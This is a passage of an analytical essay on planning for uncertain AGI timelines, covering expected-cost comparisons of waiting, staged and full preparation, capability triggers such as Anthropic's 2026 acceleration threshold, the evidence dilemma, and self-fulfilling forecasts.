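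One objection to this comparison is that it considers only the least expensive and most useful kinds of early preparation. Unlike a trained expert, a law that blocks good research isn't useful if AGI arrives late. The downsides of acting early are also easy to overlook because they are spread over many people and years. Anyone can defend one more precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, so the argument for early preparation has no obvious stopping point. That argument is convincing for inexpensive measures with other uses, but much weaker for expensive measures that help only if AGI comes soon.

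### Which policies depend on a timeline?

Sarma and colleagues therefore separate policies that are useful under any timeline from those that make sense only under some. They also suggest what evidence should prompt each kind of policy.

| Policy | Does it depend on a timeline? | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts in government, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums | No | Now |
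| Support for research, training and computing infrastructure | No | Continuously |
| Strict safety requirements in the near term | Yes, they assume AGI could come soon | When AI shows a dangerous ability, ideally before release |
| Waiting to see how AI affects jobs | Yes, it assumes that change will be slow | When jobs or wages change, with support systems built beforehand |

The main benefit of sorting policies this way is exposing hidden assumptions. A labour ministry's decision to wait and see is sensible only if jobs disappear slowly enough for it to respond, though the ministry may think it has avoided making a forecast.

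For security, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so governments need access to models before companies release them.

The policies that suit every timeline are also the least controversial. A government could hire all the experts it needs and still have no plan for what to do when they find something alarming. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that many of these preparations wouldn't be ready in time if AGI arrives within the next few years.

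### A worked example with three plans

Suppose a government can wait, prepare fully or follow a staged plan. Under the staged plan, it pays for monitoring and basic preparations now and does the rest if it sees a warning. The figures are invented. The loss of 40 under the staged plan includes the cost of finishing the preparations in a hurry.

expected total = cost now + (chance of early AGI × loss if AGI is early)

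| Plan | Cost now | Loss if AGI is early | Total at a 2% chance | Total at a 20% chance | Total at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 2 | 20 | 50 |
| Staged plan | 3 | 40 | 3.8 | 11 | 23 |
| Prepare fully | 10 | 20 | 10.4 | 14 | 20 |

Full preparation costs 10 more than waiting and cuts the loss from early AGI by 80, so it is the better choice if the chance of early AGI is above 10/80, or 12.5%.

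The staged plan costs 3 and cuts the loss by 60, so it is better than waiting if the chance is above 5%. Full preparation costs 7 more and cuts the loss by another 20, so it is better than the staged plan only if the chance is above 35%. The staged plan is therefore the best of the three between 5% and 35%.

A planner who thinks the chance is 10% and one who thinks it is 30% should choose the same plan, despite their large disagreement about timelines. The staged plan also limits the loss from a wrong estimate. At any chance up to 50%, its expected total is at most 3 higher than that of the best plan. Waiting when the chance is really 20% raises the expected total by 9 compared with the staged plan, and preparing fully when it is really 2% raises it by 8.4 compared with waiting.

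An AGI timeline is only one input to this calculation. Sarma and colleagues note that officials can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would help. The choice depends just as much on the estimate that full preparation would cut the loss from 100 to 20, and for real policies such an estimate may be even less certain than the timeline.

### When the warning comes too late

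The staged plan works only if the government notices the warning and has time to respond. If progress is too fast for that, the government pays 3 and still loses 100. The staged plan is then worse than waiting, whatever the chance of early AGI, so the choice is again between waiting and preparing fully.

If *q* is the chance that the warning comes in time, the staged plan's average loss from early AGI is 100 − 60*q*.

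| Chance that the warning comes in time | The staged plan is best if the chance of early AGI is |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% to 35% |
| 70% | About 7% to 18% |
| 50% | 10% to 14% |
| 40% or less | Never |

Suppose two planners both give early AGI a 20% chance. The one who is sure that the warning will come in time should choose the staged plan, while the one who gives that only a 50% chance should prepare fully now. Forecasts of how fast AI will improve just before AGI can therefore matter as much as forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

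Faster progress doesn't always favour more preparation, though. If early AGI has a 10% chance and would come without usable warning, the expected total is 10 for waiting and 12 for full preparation. With these figures, a government would do better to wait and accept the risk, but full preparation would be better if the possible loss were large enough.

### Acting on a capability instead of a date

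A trigger is a rule for when to act on a warning. AI companies' capability thresholds are triggers, and the promises attached to them are often called if-then commitments. People can use triggers without agreeing on when a dangerous ability will arrive.

Companies wrote these rules before anyone knew how to measure the risks well. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends this by arguing that research alone could take decades to produce mature standards. He compares the rules to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as problems appear. He would rather critics ask how often companies revise their rules than complain that the first versions lack rigour.

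But a company can also use a revision to avoid an inconvenient promise. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4, which needed the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had already dropped the promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy did define the dangerous capabilities that would require ASL-4. But the current policy still lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that the company had originally promised.

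thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes a broader objection to the company's 2026 rewrite. Because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, he reads it as a plan and not as a set of commitments. Karnofsky is right that early rules need revision, but outsiders then need a way to tell whether a company has learned something or just wants to avoid the consequences. A revision is easier to trust if the company publishes its reasons well before any model comes close to the threshold.

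Governments have also been slow to respond to AI milestones. Sarma and colleagues observe that no single milestone changed policy dramatically, even though AI has passed professional exams, mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and gained users very quickly. They suggest that thresholds are hard to define in advance, that people disagree about their significance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They therefore recommend using triggers to prompt a reassessment rather than an automatic response.

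This caution is reasonable for drastic measures, but a reassessment can turn into a long argument while AI keeps improving. A trigger could start a small automatic step, such as an outside review or a short pause, and leave anything more drastic to a later decision. The milestones that governments ignored had no agreed response, so they don't show that such a trigger would fail.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

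Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is a recent test of a trigger. Cotra paraphrases the policy that took effect in July 2026 as setting two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

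According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to make its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything in its own AI development by the time it reaches this threshold.

In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the "early warning threshold". On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed it already.

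On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but that this was uncertain. The next day, it determined that the company itself had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

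The wording of the threshold explains part of the disagreement. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a confidence interval that extended above and below 2, so it was unclear from the measurement whether progress had doubled. The threshold also covers acceleration that Anthropic *expects*, which lets the company act before it has proof but makes a trigger that was supposed to avoid arguments about timelines depend partly on a forecast.

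If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, Anthropic took almost four months to recognise that it had crossed the line. At twice the old pace, that is nearly eight months' worth of progress. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company warned investors it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one again. In the worked example, this would mean a low *q*.

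On 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week delay, which he said would give Anthropic time to improve the next model's security and alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). If the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay. Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The company has introduced a 14-day wait before a frontier model can help with AI research, except for safety work.

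The timing suggests but doesn't establish that the threshold influenced these decisions. Amodei said only that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Still, Anthropic responded much more strongly than governments had to earlier milestones, though only after months of uncertainty about whether it had reached the threshold.

A company's trigger doesn't slow its competitors either, which is one reason to prefer a legal requirement. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei has asked Congress to impose a longer wait, and he wants a qualified agency to be able to extend it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan depends too much on trustworthy regulators, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition.

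### Do governments have to wait for evidence?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and acting too late. The dilemma arises because AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. An earlier edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, also said that after a sudden leap in capability, it could be impossible to reduce the harm by the time strong evidence appears.

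The strongest objection is that governments can act and learn at the same time. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy can produce evidence, for example by requiring companies to publish safety information, giving independent researchers access to models, or collecting reports of harm. Evidence can also support predictions of harm that hasn't happened yet. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode.

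Bommasani and colleagues also describe cases in which waiting didn't help because companies controlled the evidence. The tobacco industry suppressed independent research, and oil companies misrepresented what they knew about climate change. They don't claim that AI companies have the same motives, but Anthropic's redactions in METR's report suggest that outsiders could wait a long time without learning much more.

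This reply eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because collecting evidence takes time. The trial of language models with laboratory novices came out in 2026, when the models it tested were already out of date. A government that starts collecting evidence today will still have to make some decisions before the results arrive.

### Should planners use the 10% date?

Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argues that planners should prepare for the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, not the median date. He believes AGI could lead to human extinction, and he compares the situation to a 10% chance that aliens will land this year. In that case, few governments would plan around the year when a landing became more likely than not. In January, he put the 10% date in 2026 and called for an urgent global pause in AGI development.

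A commenter on the post, fergusq, objected that the forecasts may not describe anything dangerous. A Metaculus question about "weak AGI" requires a single system to pass four tests: a version of the Turing test, a test of language understanding, the mathematics section of an American school exam and a video game. A company could train one model to pass all four without making it good at anything else. Colbourn accepted the point but replied that nobody seemed to have done this. The commenter advised forecasting automated AI research directly, since that is what worries Colbourn.

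No single percentage suits every decision. In the worked example, full preparation cost 10 and prevented a loss of 80, so it was better than waiting when the chance of that loss was above 12.5%. A measure that costs 1 and prevents the same loss is worthwhile above 1.25%, while one that costs 40 needs a chance of at least 50%. A government might therefore test new models because of a very small risk, but demand much stronger evidence before it supports a global ban.

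Colbourn could answer that human extinction is so bad that even a very expensive measure is worthwhile at 10%. That may be right, but the conclusion then depends on how likely AGI is to cause extinction and whether a pause would prevent it, and we can't infer either from the 10% date. His case for rejecting the median is stronger, because the median is the right planning date only if preparing costs half as much as the loss it would prevent.

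### If AI is a "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, rather than drastic policies that assume superintelligence will arrive soon. A hospital with good backups, for example, can recover from ransomware whether a person or an AI wrote it.

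Some of the evidence that Sarma and colleagues review supports slow change. In a randomized trial, experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used AI tools from early 2025, though they thought the tools had made them 20% faster. A study of Danish workers found that AI had hardly any effect on the labour market through early 2024. Both studies involved much weaker AI than people have now, and METR's later study of programmers found modest speed-ups. But regulation, legal liability and the difficulty of reorganising a workplace will slow adoption even if AI is excellent.

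According to Sarma and colleagues, the essay also argues that real-world barriers help determine whether a new ability gives attackers an advantage. The laboratory trial is a good example of such barriers, because AI with expert-level test scores made no measurable difference to how many novices finished.

The strongest objection is that slow adoption by ordinary businesses doesn't protect anyone from early adopters. A criminal doesn't need the rest of the economy to use AI, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside knows it exists. Resilience spreads slowly too. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful AI system may also take years to replace the old software that makes it vulnerable.

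Resilience is therefore worth building under any timeline, and it also protects against dangers that nobody predicted. But it is not enough if dangerous abilities arrive faster than society can build its defences, which is what people with short timelines worry about most.

### Forecasts that change what happens

An AGI forecast can also affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The semiconductor industry based its plans on the law, and companies worked to keep up with it because they expected their competitors to.

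A prediction that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and talented people, which may bring it closer. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2030 would be 20% if nobody published a forecast, and every 10 percentage points in the published forecast add 4 points to the real chance. If forecasters publish 20%, the chance rises to 28% and their forecast is too low. Only a forecast of about 33% would be right, because it would add about 13 points to the original 20.

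Competition between companies can strengthen this effect. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence pushes its competitors to race too, though the company justifies it as a way to spread good safety practices. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, so a mistaken expectation can spread through both groups and seem better supported than it is.

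A warning can make the event it predicts less likely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI doesn't carry a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the risk through their choices. Suppose the chance of a major cyberattack is 30% without new defences, and publishing that forecast persuades companies to fix enough flaws to cut it to 15%. If no attack happens, people may call the forecasters alarmist, even though their warning halved the risk.

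Forecasters can reduce this confusion by giving one probability that assumes no new protections and another that assumes them, as the experts in the MIT FutureTech survey did.
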